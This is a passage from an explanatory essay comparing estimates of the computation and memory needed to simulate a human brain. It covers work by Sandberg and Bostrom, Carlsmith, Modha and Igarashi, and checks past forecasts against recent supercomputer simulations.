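The range in the top row is lower than the 100,000 operations per neuron used in the second row of the earlier table because it allows for coarser time steps. The bottom row comes from the run that GeekWire covered, which had hundreds of compartments per neuron, and uses the 7.31 PFlop/s that the program sustained. Using Fugaku's peak speed instead would give about 10^23. Applying either figure to a whole brain is unrealistic in one respect, because four-fifths of the brain's neurons are in the cerebellum, and most of those are tiny cells that would not need hundreds of compartments.

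Zanichelli and colleagues also estimated the computing power needed for two whole-brain models. The simpler one has leaky integrate-and-fire neurons. The other divides each neuron into five compartments and has synapses that briefly weaken or strengthen with use. They considered two to five compartments often enough to capture how a neuron's branches and cell body interact. They concluded that either model would need a very large cluster, but one within reach of the biggest AI systems of 2025, such as xAI's Colossus, which was rated at over 100 exaflops. That rating is for 16-bit numbers, which are much less precise than the ones most scientific programs use. Both models leave out long-term plasticity, so a brain simulated this way could not form new memories.

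Wang and Aimone drew a graph of how the computation needed to simulate one second of brain activity might rise. It starts with growing networks of simple neurons and then, at human size, adds randomness in each synapse, branching neurons and learning. The scale goes up to 10^27 floating-point operations, a billion times what an exascale machine can do in a second. They call their view of these requirements speculative, and the graph is best read as a warning that adding detail could increase the computation far more than increasing the network's size has.

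### How wider estimates use simulations

The best-known estimates of the brain's computing power rely more on counting than on scaling up from runs. Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom's *Whole Brain Emulation Roadmap* (2008) estimated what it would take to copy a brain at different levels of detail. According to Zanichelli and colleagues, the results range from 10^15 to 10^30 FLOP/s and from 5 × 10^15 to about 10^28 bits of storage. The lowest storage figure is about six bytes for each of 10^14 synapses, which is close to what simulation programs use, but no run corresponds to the highest figure.

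In a 2020 report, Joe Carlsmith instead estimated how much computation would match what the brain can do. *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely* (2023) summarises his four methods. The first counts neurons and estimates the computation in each, as the formula above does. The second starts from the computation a computer needs to do the job of a well-understood brain region. The third starts from the brain's energy use and the minimum energy physics requires to erase a bit. The fourth compares communication in the brain with communication in computers. The summary gives his overall range as 10^15 to 10^21.

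Only the first of these methods relies much on simulations, and it uses them to estimate how much computation a single neuron or synapse requires. Because it doesn't use a supercomputer's rated speed or a slowdown factor, it avoids counting the wasted computing capacity that inflates estimates from the K run. Someone still has to decide which details of a neuron matter, and the builders of a large simulation make that decision before they run it.

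Later writers have tended to reduce these ranges to one number. *Estimating the Scale of Digital Minds* (2026) adopts 10^15 FLOP/s as Carlsmith's preferred estimate for brain-like competence achieved in a brain-like way, and separates this from the computing power needed to model cells accurately. *The Cognitive Kardashev Scale* (2026) uses 10^16 FLOP/s and 10^15 bytes as one "brain-equivalent". It counts synaptic events as floating-point operations, and acknowledges that including branches, neuromodulators and non-neuronal cells would raise the figure by orders of magnitude. The paper presents its unit as a rough yardstick and does not claim that this much computing power would reproduce a mind.

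Collecting more estimates doesn't solve the problem. In a discussion of how much energy a simulated brain would use, Sandberg remarks that assuming a number of operations per second "will give you any answer you want". He notes that AI Impacts found a median of 10^18 among published figures, and that he once used 10^22 to 10^25 "just to be on the safe side". The published figures mix estimates for simulating cells with estimates for matching abilities, so their median is not a good estimate of either.

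### IBM's forecast for 2019, and later ones

In 2009 Modha predicted that a near real-time human-scale simulation "may become possible" in 2019, on a supercomputer with one exaflop per second and 4 petabytes of memory. He projected the trend in supercomputer speeds ten years ahead and compared it with the requirements he had estimated from the cat-scale run.

He was wrong about the date. No machine on the TOP500 list reached an exaflop per second until 2022, and the largest cortex simulation of 2019, the sheet on the K computer, had 6 billion neurons and ran 322 times slower than real time.

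Modha's memory estimate has held up well. CerebroSim needs at least 2.7 petabytes, which is close to his figure, although it stores no synapses and has only half as many as the 200 trillion IBM assumed. His speed estimate now looks much too low for the programs people write. El Capitan, an American supercomputer, has 1.74 exaflops and 5.4 petabytes of fast memory, according to Zanichelli and colleagues, and CerebroSim had a peak of 2.2 exaflops available. IBM had called a simulation "near real-time" when it ran ten times slower than a brain. To meet even that standard, CerebroSim's 2,900-second run would have needed to simulate almost five minutes of biological time. Feng and colleagues don't claim that it did, and the Digital Brain ran 65 times slower than a brain. Machines that meet Modha's specification therefore exist, but nobody has reported the simulation he expected them to run.

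Igarashi and colleagues made a similar forecast in 2019. They calculated that a full human cortex and cerebellum would need a little over four times the resources of their sheet, and wrote that the exascale machines of the 2020s would be able to run realistic spiking simulations of the whole brain. If a machine 100 times as powerful as K did four times the work with no loss of efficiency, it would run about 13 times slower than real time. Considering only size, the forecast was good, since both Chinese simulations have 86 billion neurons.

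Igarashi has since become much more cautious. In *Future projections for mammalian whole-brain simulations* (2025), he expects a cellular-level simulation of a whole mouse brain around 2034, a marmoset brain around 2044, and a human brain probably later than that. Although Lu and colleagues had described their 86-billion-neuron model in 2022, he writes that nobody had simulated a whole human brain by 2024, for lack of both computing power and measurements of the brain. He bases his forecast on trends in identifying cell types, mapping connections and recording activity as well as in supercomputers, so he evidently would not count a network of the right size with randomly chosen connections as a success.

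Neuroscientists in general expect whole brain emulation to take longer. In a survey reported in *What are memories made of?*, their median estimates for the first whole brain emulation were about 2045 for the roundworm *C. elegans*, 2065 for a mouse and 2125 for a human. The roundworm has 302 neurons, and any laptop has enough computing power to simulate them as point neurons.
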